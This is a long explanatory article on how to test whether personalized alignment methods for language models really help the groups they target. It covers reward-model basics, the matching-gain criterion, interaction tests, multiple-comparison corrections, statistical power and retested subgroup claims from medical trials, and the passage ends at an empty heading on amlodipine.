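# Testing whether personalized alignment methods help the subgroups they target

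## What it means for personalization to help a subgroup

Personalized alignment methods adapt a language model to an individual or a group instead of to the pooled preferences of all its users. Group-adaptive alignment methods do this for defined groups, such as speakers of one language, people over 65, or beginners in a subject. Developers who use such a method usually claim that it serves the group better than an ordinary model would. This is a causal claim, like the claim that a drug works better in women than in men, and it needs the same kind of evidence.

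### From preference data to a group's own model

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Developers then align it, which means training it to respond as people want. They commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. After that they collect comparisons: people see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to these choices, a second model that gives every response a score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

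P(a person prefers y to y′ for prompt x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training finds the r that makes the recorded choices most likely. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses while keeping it close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the recorded choices.

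That formula does not depend on who is choosing. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the personalized version as r(x, y, u), where u is the user, and defines the goal as finding the model with the highest expected reward for each user. One person rarely gives enough feedback to learn from, so many methods pool people with similar preferences and replace u with a group.

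There are three main ways to adapt a model to a group. The easiest is prompting, which requires no training. The developer adds instructions or facts about the group to the text that the model reads before it responds. The second is to fine-tune a copy of the model, or a small add-on module, on the group's data, which gives the group its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The third is to condition the reward model on a group label, so that the same response gets different scores for different groups, and use those scores to steer the language model.

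### Why pooled training can fail a group

The case for personalization starts from the concern that training on pooled preferences favors the majority. In a simple example from *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026), 60% of the people supplying comparisons like direct responses and 40% like careful caveats, so a model trained on everyone's choices will be direct with everyone.

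Training on pooled preferences can leave users worse off on average, even when most of them get the response they prefer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that seeing the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 10 points each. Showing it to everyone raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but four users in five prefer the response without it. Comparisons record which response a person prefers and very little about how much. The paper proves that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons, given unlimited data on evenly sampled pairs, ranks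 responses by how often they beat the alternatives, a voting rule called Borda count.

Pooled training can fail to serve even the average user well. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the reward model as modeling a "mythical" representative user. They measure the resulting harm as distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers. They show that with one comparison per user, every method has a distortion above 1 in some cases, and that RLHF and DPO can do far worse than the best method.

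Direct evidence of harm to minorities is weaker than the theory. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical responses. One pooled reward model agreed with the best-served group's choices 56.2% of the time and with the worst-served group's 40.3% of the time. Training separate reward models for inferred clusters of raters raised overall agreement from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6. But a coin flip would agree half the time, so the pooled model was a very weak baseline. The groups were also equal in size, which makes the simulation an odd test of how a majority affects a minority.

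The problem can come from supervised fine-tuning as well as from reward models. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that fine-tuning tends to overfit to majority behaviour; reinforcement learning then keeps the model close to that starting point. Focusing training on a small group also does not make up for a shortage of data about it. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examined a method that optimizes for whichever group has the lowest reward, and found that the minority had to supply roughly 20% of the data before the minority's results came near the majority's.

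### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Gârbacea concludes that personalization offers "a genuine Pareto improvement", meaning that some users gain and nobody loses. The empirical support in that passage is an average gain of 15–30% over non-personalized baselines on the LaMP benchmark, but some users could still lose even if the average improves. Gârbacea moves from the observation that people differ to the conclusion that adapting to their differences helps them, which requires at least four separate claims in between.

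Potential-outcome notation, which statisticians use for causal questions, distinguishes them. Each user has one outcome for every model they might receive: Y(0) under the pooled model trained on all groups' data, Y(a) under the model tuned to group A, and Y(b) under the model tuned to group B. Higher values are better. V(g, m) is the average of Y(m) among members of group g, and p(g) is the group's share of users.

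The weakest claim is that the groups have different preferences. Let L(x; y, y′) equal 1 if a person would choose y over y′ for prompt x, and 0 otherwise. The claim is that, for some prompt and pair of responses,

E[L(x; y, y′) | A] ≠ E[L(x; y, y′) | B]

Two groups can differ in their preferences without the difference mattering in practice. If 90% of one group and 60% of the other prefer the same response, that response is still the majority choice in both.

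A developer may instead claim that the tuned model behaves differently, a claim that doesn't depend on any user's judgement. If T(m) is the text a user receives under model m, the claim is that T(a) and T(0) have different distributions.

Next comes the claim that the group gains over the pooled model. For group A:

V(A, a) − V(A, 0) > 0

Most readers will take "helps" to mean that the group gained. That leaves open why it gained, because tuning can improve a model for everybody, for instance when one group's data happen to contain better-written responses.

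The most demanding claim is that assigning models by group beats giving everyone the best single model. The difference is the matching gain:

matching gain = [p(A)V(A, a) + p(B)V(B, b)] − the largest value, over m = 0, a, b, of [p(A)V(A, m) + p(B)V(B, m)]

The definition follows work on personalized medicine. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Personalized Medicine With Software* (Kapelner, Bleich and colleagues, 2021) defines the value of an assignment rule as the average outcome if doctors follow it, and its improvement as that value minus the value of what doctors would otherwise do. Kapelner and colleagues regard beating a rule that gives everyone the better treatment as the gold standard of proof that personalization works. They also note that this comparison is conservative, and prefer random assignment as the baseline when neither treatment is clearly superior.

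### A worked example

Suppose that two groups of equal size score three models out of 100.

| | Pooled model | A-tuned model | B-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 66 | 68 |
| Group B | 60 | 63 | 70 |
| Average, equal groups | 60 | 64.5 | 69 |

Group A scores 6 points higher with its own model than with the pooled model, and group B scores 10 points higher with its own. A study that made only this comparison would report that personalization helped both groups.

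A user's matched model is the one tuned to their own group, and their mismatched model is the one tuned to the other group. Group B scores 7 points higher with its matched model than with its mismatched one, but Group A scores 2 points lower. If every user gets their matched model, the average score is (66 + 70)/2 = 68. If everyone gets the B-tuned model, the average is 69, so the matching gain is −1. With these scores, a developer should give everyone the B-tuned model and doesn't need to ask users which group they belong to.

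A test for a subgroup effect would not have detected this problem. A subgroup effect, or interaction, is the difference between groups in how much an intervention changes the outcome. Switching from the A-tuned to the B-tuned model adds 2 points in group A and 7 in group B, so the interaction is 5 points. With enough users, that would be statistically significant, but both groups prefer the B-tuned model and differ only in how strongly. Matching requires a crossover interaction, in which the best option for one group is not the best for another. Medical statisticians also call this a qualitative or disordinal interaction, as does *Quint*, a paper on software for finding such patient subgroups.

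Moving from "B-tuned for everyone" to matching changes the model only for group A, so it changes the average by p(A) × (66 − 68) = −1. Moving from "A-tuned for everyone" changes the model only for group B, so it changes the average by p(B) × (70 − 63) = 3.5. Moving from "pooled for everyone" adds 8. The matching gain is the smallest of these three numbers, so it is negative whenever either group does better with the other's model. The interaction is the sum of the two matched-minus-mismatched differences, −2 and 7, so a large benefit in one group can hide a loss in the other.

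Suppose group A scores the B-tuned model 64 instead of 68. Each group then prefers its own model, the interaction rises to 9, and matching wins by 68 to 67. If group A made up only a tenth of users, its members would still gain 2 points each from their own model, but the average gain from matching would shrink to 0.2. Studies therefore have to report a small group's own gain as well as the average.

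Matching can also do much better than a single policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the clearest example. Two types of user are equally common, and each type values a different one of two responses at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy averages 1/2, while matching averages 1. How often real groups and models come close to this pattern is an empirical question.

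The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same data. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (Imai and Li, 2019) compares a rule with random assignment of the same treatments in the same proportions. In the table above, assigning the two tuned models by coin flip would average 66.75. Matching scores 1.25 points higher, which shows that group membership carries some information about who benefits from which model. But matching still scores one point lower than giving everyone the B-tuned model.

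Averages can also hide a group that does worse with its own model than with the pooled one. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, found this in a model that screens for sleep apnea. Adding sex and age group to the model cut its overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30, and the same effects appeared in test data. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose that every group should do at least as well with its own model as with the pooled one, and at least as well as with any other group's. Group A in the table passes the first test but fails the second, so its members would get better service by claiming to belong to group B.

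### Which outcome counts

All of these definitions depend on Y, which should be the benefit that matters to users, such as a solved problem, an explanation they understand, or satisfaction that lasts beyond the first reading. A proxy outcome is a measure that researchers use in place of that benefit. One common proxy is reward-model accuracy, the share of recorded choices that a reward model predicts correctly. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) discusses the "proxy gap" between that accuracy and the quality of the language model produced using the reward model. Another common proxy is scores from a separate language model acting as judge, which can mislead. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people judged personalized responses no better than generic ones, while model judges widely rated them as better.

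The usefulness of a proxy therefore depends on the claim being tested. High accuracy at predicting each group's choices is good evidence that the groups' preferences differ. It is weak evidence that either group would be better off with its own model, and almost no evidence about whether one model could have served both.

### Why compare with medicine

Doctors have long faced the problem shown in the A/B table. A trial reports that one treatment is better on average, but an individual patient may differ from the average. In *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025) note that even in strongly positive trials, some patients get no benefit and may still suffer side effects. They count variation between patients as clinically important only if it could justify different treatment recommendations, which is close to requiring a matching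 gain. Of 65 reports that modelled such variation, 24 found variation that was both credible and clinically important.

Medicine also has decades of retests of subgroup claims. *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* covers 64 randomized trials that made 117 subgroup claims in their abstracts. Only 46 of the claims had support from a statistically significant interaction. Later studies tried to corroborate five of those 46, and none succeeded. Alignment research has no comparable record yet, so medicine's is the best available guide to how often plausible subgroup claims are corroborated.

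The comparison is imperfect because survival has the same meaning in every patient group, whereas people report their preferences on a scale that each interprets for themselves. If group B rates everything 10 points higher, the offset cancels when researchers compare models within a group. But if group B spreads its ratings over a range twice as wide, its measured effects double, and an interaction appears even though the underlying benefits may be identical.

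Language models are much easier to test than drugs. Causal inference is hard because a person normally receives one treatment, and the outcome under the alternative stays unknown. But a tuned and an untuned version of a model can answer the same prompt within seconds, and one user can rate both answers without knowing which is which. Comparing groups is harder when users write their own prompts, because a difference between groups may come partly from what they ask. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like technical detail. Rerunning the model also doesn't help researchers measure slow outcomes. A student who has spent a term with one tutor model cannot go back and spend the same term with another, so researchers have to randomize students between models, as medical trials do with patients.

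## How chance produces and hides subgroup effects

Suppose members of a group read pairs of responses, one from their matched model and one from the pooled model, and pick the one they prefer without knowing which is which. The win rate is the share of judgments that favor the matched model, so 50% means no overall preference. Another sample of people and prompts would give a slightly different win rate, and the standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For n independent judgments with a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about √(0.25/n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 judgments and 2.5 points for 400.

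A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from 50% as the one observed if the group had no preference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which happens when the win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. A group with no preference will therefore produce a significant result about one time in 20.

### Testing many groups

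A study of personalization can easily run dozens of tests. If there are no real effects, each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. For k independent tests, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95^k, so

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95^k

If there are no real effects and each independent test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. Rating five groups on four outcomes takes 20 tests. Splitting patients by astrological sign, as one famous heart-attack trial did, creates twelve groups and a 46% chance of a false positive. Testing every pairing of five user personality traits with five model traits takes 25 tests and raises the chance to 72%. Statisticians call this growth in false positives multiplicity.

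Results from tests on the same people are usually correlated, because someone who finds a response clear will probably also find it helpful. This correlation makes false positives cluster, which lowers the chance of getting at least one but leaves the expected number at one in every 20 tests. A group that looks good on clarity by chance will tend to look good on helpfulness too, and a reader may mistake the agreement for confirmation that the effect is real.

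### Forking paths

A researcher can run a single test and still have a multiplicity problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe analyses in which different data would have led to a different test. They distinguish this from fishing, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best one. Suppose a researcher collects ratings of clarity and helpfulness, notices that the gap is larger on clarity, and tests only clarity at the 5% level. If the two ratings are independent and there is no true gap on either, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as if the researcher had run both tests.

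None of this requires dishonesty. Gelman and Loken give the example of a paper by Petersen and colleagues, which reported that the link between men's arm size and their views on redistribution depended on their social status. Among the American subjects, this interaction was not significant until the researchers dropped two survey items that had proved unreliable in that group. Dropping unreliable items is sensible, but the researchers chose which ones to drop after seeing the data.

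Alignment studies involve many such choices. For example, a researcher testing whether a model tuned to older users serves them better could define "older" as starting at 60, 65 or 70, and could measure clarity or helpfulness. With two possible judge models, three prompt sets and three random seeds for training, these choices alone allow 108 defensible analyses. A researcher who picks among them after seeing some results has far more than one chance of a false positive, though not 108 separate chances, because the analyses overlap heavily.

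Changing the judge, or even rerunning the same one, can change the outcome on many prompts while barely moving the average score. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, held two models' answers to 500 prompts fixed and had GPT-4.1 choose between them. Rerunning the same setup moved the average score by about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. In an earlier set of runs, switching the judge to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of outcomes and barely moved the average, while switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% and lowered the average by about four points. These changes mostly cancel out over 500 prompts, but they would cancel less completely in a subgroup of 40, so the subgroup's average could move more.

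Equally accurate judges can also err in different directions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models as judges of whether answers were correct. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but the share of a judge's errors that were too lenient varied by up to 56.1 points between models. A judge's leniency doesn't distort a comparison between groups if it affects both equally, but it can look like a subgroup effect if one group's prompts produce more borderline answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning altered several majority verdicts, although that test used only ten questions.

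Results also vary with the seed, the number that starts the random parts of training. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), one alignment method beat another by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points with three different seeds. The same method won each time, but its margin varied by more than a point. That much variation would matter to a claim that tuning helped one group a single point more than another.

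The most direct measurement of how much such choices can change results comes from social science. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 language models to label text and then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels, many of them about differences between groups. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt wording produced a statistically significant one. A researcher could exploit this by deliberately searching for such a combination. But even a reasonable setup picked at random gave a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the strongest models in the study, more often because it missed a real effect than because it showed a false one.

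Gelman and Loken doubt the common reply from researchers that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data showed. They compare two teams that published studies of the menstrual cycle in the same journal in the same year. One team counted days 6–14 as fertile and compared them with all other days. The other counted days 7–14 as fertile and compared them with days 17–25. Each team found significant results with its own rule.

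One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers fix the whole protocol before they collect data. Gelman and Loken admit that they could hardly do this for most of their own projects, which often reuse public data they already know. Where new data are easy to get, they suggest following each exploratory study with a preregistered replication. This suits alignment researchers well, since they can usually collect new judgments within weeks.

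### Significant in one group but not in the other

Suppose that 400 people in each of two groups make one judgment each. The matched model wins 56% of the time in group A (p = 0.016) and 52% in group B (p = 0.42). It is tempting to report that the method helps group A but not group B. To find out whether the groups differ, the researcher has to test the difference itself:

z = (d(A) − d(B)) / √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

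Here d is each group's estimated effect and SE is its standard error. The difference is 4 points and its standard error is √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5, so z is 1.13 and p is 0.26. Two groups with the same true effect would often show a difference this large. Gelman and Stern (2006) make this point in the title of their paper, *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. Even p = 0.005 in one group and p = 0.2 in the other would not be good evidence of a difference, as *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows. The two estimates would be only about 1.5 standard errors apart, and the standard error of their difference is 1.4 times as large as either estimate's.

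In *Interaction revisited*, Altman and Bland (2003) recommend this formula, the interaction test, for comparing subgroups. Their example is hormone replacement therapy, which reduced fracture risk by 33% in trials of younger women (p = 0.03) and by 12% in trials of older women (p = 0.22). The interaction test gave p = 0.2, so there was no good evidence that the effect depended on age. They add that the two estimates must come from different people, so a researcher cannot use the formula to compare older users with all users, a group that includes the older ones.

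A difference in significance is especially easy to mistake for a difference in effect when groups are small. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) describes a hypothetical trial in which a drug reduces deaths by 27% in 500 older patients and by 29% in 260 younger ones. Only the result for older patients is significant, because there are more of them. The interaction test gives p = 0.89, so the trial provides no evidence that the drug's effect differs by age.

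Testing each subgroup separately also often produces false subgroup effects. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) simulated trials with no difference between subgroups. Separate tests wrongly suggested a difference in 7–66% of cases, depending on whether the treatment worked overall, while interaction tests did so in 5%, the expected rate. Scientists often make the mistake of relying on separate tests. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) found 157 articles in leading journals that compared two effects, and 79 of them used the incorrect procedure.

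The result of an interaction test also depends on the scale used to measure the gain. Suppose tuning raises the share of solved problems from 50% to 60% in one group and from 90% to 95% in another. The first group gains more in percentage points (10 against 5), but the second gains more in odds of success, which rise by a factor of 2.1 against 1.5 in the first. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) reports a real example from a trial of ultrasound for infants with suspected hip problems. The interaction had p = 0.14 when comparing risk ratios and p < 0.001 when comparing odds ratios or risk differences. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. Plain differences are the natural choice for the matching gain, which is itself a difference between averages.

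### How many judgments a study needs

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result when the effect is real. To reach 80% power at the 5% significance level, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the threshold, and 0.84 more so that 80% of results fall beyond it. For a true win rate of 55%, that means 0.05 = 2.8 × √(0.25/n), or

n = 2.8² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 independent judgments

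*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the general version of this formula for comparing two models on a set of test questions.

Detecting a 5-point difference between two groups takes much more data. With n judgments in each group, the variance of the difference is 0.25/n + 0.25/n, so

n = 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,568 judgments in each group

That is 3,136 in total, four times as many as before. Each group has only half the data, which doubles the variance of its estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again.

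More generally, detecting an interaction r times as large as the overall effect takes 4/r² times the sample needed to detect the overall effect. An interaction a fifth as large needs 100 times as many judgments. The simulations by Brookes and colleagues gave the same multipliers. A follow-up paper, *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004), reports that a trial with 80% power for its overall effect has only 29% power for an interaction of the same size. A nonsignificant interaction in such a trial is very weak evidence that the groups respond alike. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that these tests can create "a false sense of consistency".

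Even more judgments are needed when the groups supply unequal numbers of them. If group A supplies only a tenth of the judgments, detecting the same 5-point difference takes about 8,700 in total.

The crossover interactions that matching requires are easier to detect. Suppose a study compares the A-tuned model directly with the B-tuned model, and each group picks its own model 55% of the time. The A-tuned model then wins 55% of judgments in group A and 45% in group B, a 10-point interaction that takes only 392 judgments per group to detect. But to show that each group prefers its own model, the study needs a significant result in both groups. With 784 judgments per group, each test succeeds 80% of the time, so both succeed only 64% of the time.

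All of these numbers assume independent judgments. In practice one person often judges many pairs, and someone who likes long answers will tend to favor the same model every time. If each person gives m judgments and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with independent judgments by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

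With 10 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.2 among them, the design effect is 2.8, so the 784 judgments become about 2,195, from 220 people. Asking each person for 100 judgments reduces the number of people only to about 163, and further ratings per person cannot reduce it below 157. Recruiting more people is therefore usually better than asking each person for more ratings.

The same problem arises whenever test items come in clusters. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that standard errors that ignored the clustering were about three times too small. A sample size based on them would be about a ninth of the number of questions needed. The problem is extreme when a study trains only one model per group, because the random variation from that single training run affects every judgment of the model. Adding raters does not average out this variation,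 so researchers have to train several models per group.

### Why significant effects from small samples are too large

Low power also makes statistically significant results misleading. Suppose a group's true win rate is 52%, and a study collects 100 judgments. The standard error is 5 points, so a result is significant only if it is at least 9.8 points from 50%. Every significant estimate is therefore at least 4.9 times the size of the true 2-point effect. Under the normal approximation, about 7% of such studies find a significant result, and their estimates average about 12 points in size, six times the true effect. About 13% of the significant results favor the wrong model. Statisticians call the exaggeration a Type M error, for magnitude, and the reversal a Type S error, for sign.

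Exaggerated estimates also make it harder to plan replications. Gelman and Loken recount how Nosek and colleagues found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgment, then repeated the experiment before publishing. The replication had over 99% power to detect an effect as large as the first estimate, but it found no significant link (p = 0.59). A power calculation based on a significant result from a small study will usually call for too few people, so it's safer to plan around the smallest effect that would matter to users.

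### Correcting for several groups

In this example, five groups each supply 400 independent judgments comparing their matched model with the pooled model. The gain is the matched model's win rate minus 50%, with a standard error of about 2.5 points for each group. The table orders the groups by p-value, and its three cutoff columns give the largest p-value that passes at each step.

| Group | Gain (points) | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Gain after shrinkage |
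|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 4.9 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 3.2 |

Without correction, four groups have significant gains. The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result, 0.01, as the significance threshold for every group, so only group 1 passes. This keeps the chance of any false positive, known as the family-wise error rate, at or below 5%, no matter how the tests are related.

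Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Groups 1 and 2 pass and group 3 fails, so groups 4 and 5 fail too. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied the method to the published scores of nine language models, which give 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, even though the benchmark had 14,042 questions.

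The Benjamini–Hochberg method starts at the bottom of the table, with the largest p-value, and moves up. It compares each p-value with 0.05/5 times its rank, stops at the first one that passes, and accepts that row and every row above it. Group 4 fails (0.046 against 0.040) but group 3 passes, so groups 1, 2 and 3 count as discoveries. If the tests are independent or positively related, this method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among a study's claims. This guarantee is weaker than Holm's, since a study that claims effects in 40 groups may be wrong about two of them on average. That may be acceptable for choosing which groups to study further, but less so for deciding which model each group gets.

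Unlike the other three methods, hierarchical shrinkage reduces the exaggeration in the largest estimates, by moving every estimate toward the average. The five gains average 4.8 points and have a variance of about 9.0. Chance alone would produce a variance of 2.5² = 6.25, which leaves about 2.8, or 31% of the total, for real differences between the groups. The method therefore keeps 31% of each group's distance from the average. Group 1 falls from 7.5 to 5.6 points, and group 5 rises from −0.3 to 3.2.

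Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that multiplicity can stop being a problem when researchers model the groups together in this way. They challenge the aim of controlling false positives, and shrinkage does not guarantee a limit on how many occur. Shrinkage also assumes that the groups' effects come from a common distribution. With only five groups, the estimate of how much they really differ is rough, and Gelman and Loken concede that results can be sensitive to the model when there are few comparisons.

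The cutoffs in the table are for deciding whether each group gained. The interaction test checks whether some groups gained more than others. It adds up the squared distances of the groups' gains from the average gain and divides by the squared standard error. Here it gives 5.8 with 4 degrees of freedom, or p = 0.22. The data strongly support an average gain from tuning, but they don't show that group 1 gained more than group 5, even though group 1 passes every correction and group 5 passes none.

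### Does correction hide real effects in minorities?

A stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect, especially in small groups. Unexpected subgroup findings have sometimes been important. *Subgroup analysis in clinical trials* cites a heart trial in which patients with diabetes died nearly twice as often after angioplasty as after bypass surgery (p = 0.003). The finding led the US National Institutes of Health to issue a clinical alert. The result would have stayed significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 16 tests, but the same death rates in a smaller group would probably have missed the cutoff.

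Dropping the correction for multiple comparisons would help a small group very little. If a minority supplies 80 judgments and its true win rate is 55%, an uncorrected test detects the effect about 15% of the time, and a Bonferroni correction for five groups reduces that to about 5%. Reaching 80% power would take 784 judgments without the correction and about 50% more with it. The minority has about a tenth of the 784, so the shortage of data is a much bigger obstacle than the correction. Oversampling the minority addresses that shortage directly. A false positive can also hurt the minority, whose members may end up with a worse model.

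Researchers can lose less power to multiple-testing correction by naming one or two groups in advance and treating the rest as exploratory. They can also use a looser significance threshold, provided they disclose it. Godolphin and colleagues note that some analysts use 10% instead of 5% for interaction tests because power is so low, and say that analysts should agree on this beforehand. For any group that misses the threshold, reporting a confidence interval is more useful than reporting "no effect". With 80 judgments and an observed win rate of 55%, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 66%, which is consistent with either a large benefit or a moderate harm.

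Like the cutoffs, shrinkage can hide real differences in minority groups. If the table had a sixth group with only 80 judgments, and the estimated differences between groups stayed the same, shrinkage would keep just 8% of that group's distance from the average. A minority whose needs really differ would then look almost like everyone else, which is the failure personalization is supposed to correct. Researchers who shrink their estimates should print the original estimates beside them, with the number of people each is based on.

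## Subgroup claims in medical trials and what happened when they were retested

Medical researchers have retested some subgroup claims in new patients. The cases below show how convincing a false claim can look, and what a true one looked like in its first trial.

### Star signs in a heart-attack trial

*Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported on 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks in 417 hospitals. Half took aspirin for a month and half took a placebo. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group and 11.8% of the placebo group had died of vascular causes such as heart attack or stroke, a 23% reduction in the odds of death. The investigators then divided the patients by astrological sign. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% among those born under Gemini or Libra, while it lowered them by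 28% among everyone else.

The investigators included the star signs as a warning. According to a second-hand account in SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart*, the journal's editors or reviewers had asked for results by subgroup. The investigators objected in principle to searching the data this way, but agreed to publish the subgroup results with the star signs presented first.

The star-sign result would pass an interaction test. Going by the published figures, the effect in Gemini and Libra differs from that in the other ten signs by about three standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, and multiplying the p-value by 66 to correct for this gives about 0.2. Most readers dismiss the finding without doing this calculation, because they know of no reason why a birth sign should affect blood clotting.

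A doctor could more easily believe a subgroup result based on medical history than one based on star signs. In ISIS-2, aspirin also seemed not to help patients with diabetes or patients who had already had a heart attack, and its apparent effect varied about as much in these two comparisons as it did between star signs. Yet among patients with an earlier heart attack, 38 of 1,454 on aspirin had another heart attack in hospital, against 66 of 1,483 on placebo, and previous trials had found that long-term aspirin reduced deaths in such patients. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group concluded that the overall result was a better guide to aspirin's effect in each subgroup than the subgroup's own data.

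### Aspirin and strokes in women

An early finding about aspirin and sex affected official advice for years. *A randomized trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone in threatened stroke* (1978) followed 585 patients at high risk of a stroke for an average of 26 months. Aspirin reduced the risk of stroke or death by 31% overall and by 48% in men, but there was no significant trend in women. In the whole trial, 85 patients had strokes and 42 died, so the result for women was based on a fraction of those events.

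A second early trial also seemed to show a difference between the sexes. In 1988 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed labeling for doctors that recommended aspirin after a TIA only for men. One commenter objected that the evidence was a single small trial with a marginal overall result and a data-dependent subgroup analysis.

The agency largely agreed. In its final rule, *Internal Analgesic, Antipyretic, and Antirheumatic Drug Products for Over-The-Counter Human Use* (1998), the FDA acknowledged that the early trials had included very few women, and it reviewed later trials. In one, where 30% of patients were women, the effect on stroke was numerically larger in women than in men. Another, with 42% women, found a significant benefit in women, although it combined aspirin with a second drug. A Swedish trial found no benefit in either sex.

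ISIS-2 was a much larger trial, but it studied heart attacks rather than TIAs. According to the FDA's proposed rule of the same title (1996), aspirin reduced vascular deaths by 2.6 percentage points among 3,945 women and by 2.4 points among 13,125 men. The 1998 rule changed "men" to "patients", twenty years after the first trial's results were published.

No single trial had refuted the claim about women. The FDA's decision also depended on its default assumption that a drug's overall result applies to everyone unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Once the early trials no longer looked like a good reason to treat women as an exception, modest evidence of benefit in women was enough.

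Later evidence about healthy people complicated the picture. A meta-analysis pooled the results of six trials of aspirin for preventing first heart attacks and strokes. It included 95,456 people, 51,342 of them women, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP). The odds ratios below come from European Heart Network's *Antithrombotic Therapy and Other Interventions* (2023). A value under 1 means fewer events with aspirin. The last column gives the result of the interaction test, calculated from the published confidence intervals.

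| Outcome | Women | Men | Interaction p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.009 |
| Stroke | 0.83 | 1.13 | 0.009 |
| All cardiovascular events | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The early trials suggested that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women. In healthy people, it prevented strokes in women but not in men. The two sexes benefited almost equally when all cardiovascular events were combined, so a researcher could report a large sex difference or none, depending on which outcome they chose.

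The two small p-values in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. Several of the trials enrolled only one sex, so a difference between men and women in the pooled data may partly reflect other differences between the trials, such as dose. The British Doctors Study, for example, gave male doctors 500 mg of aspirin a day, far more than in ISIS-2. Alignment researchers have the same problem if they compare older users from one study with younger users from another.

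### Amlodipine in heart failure

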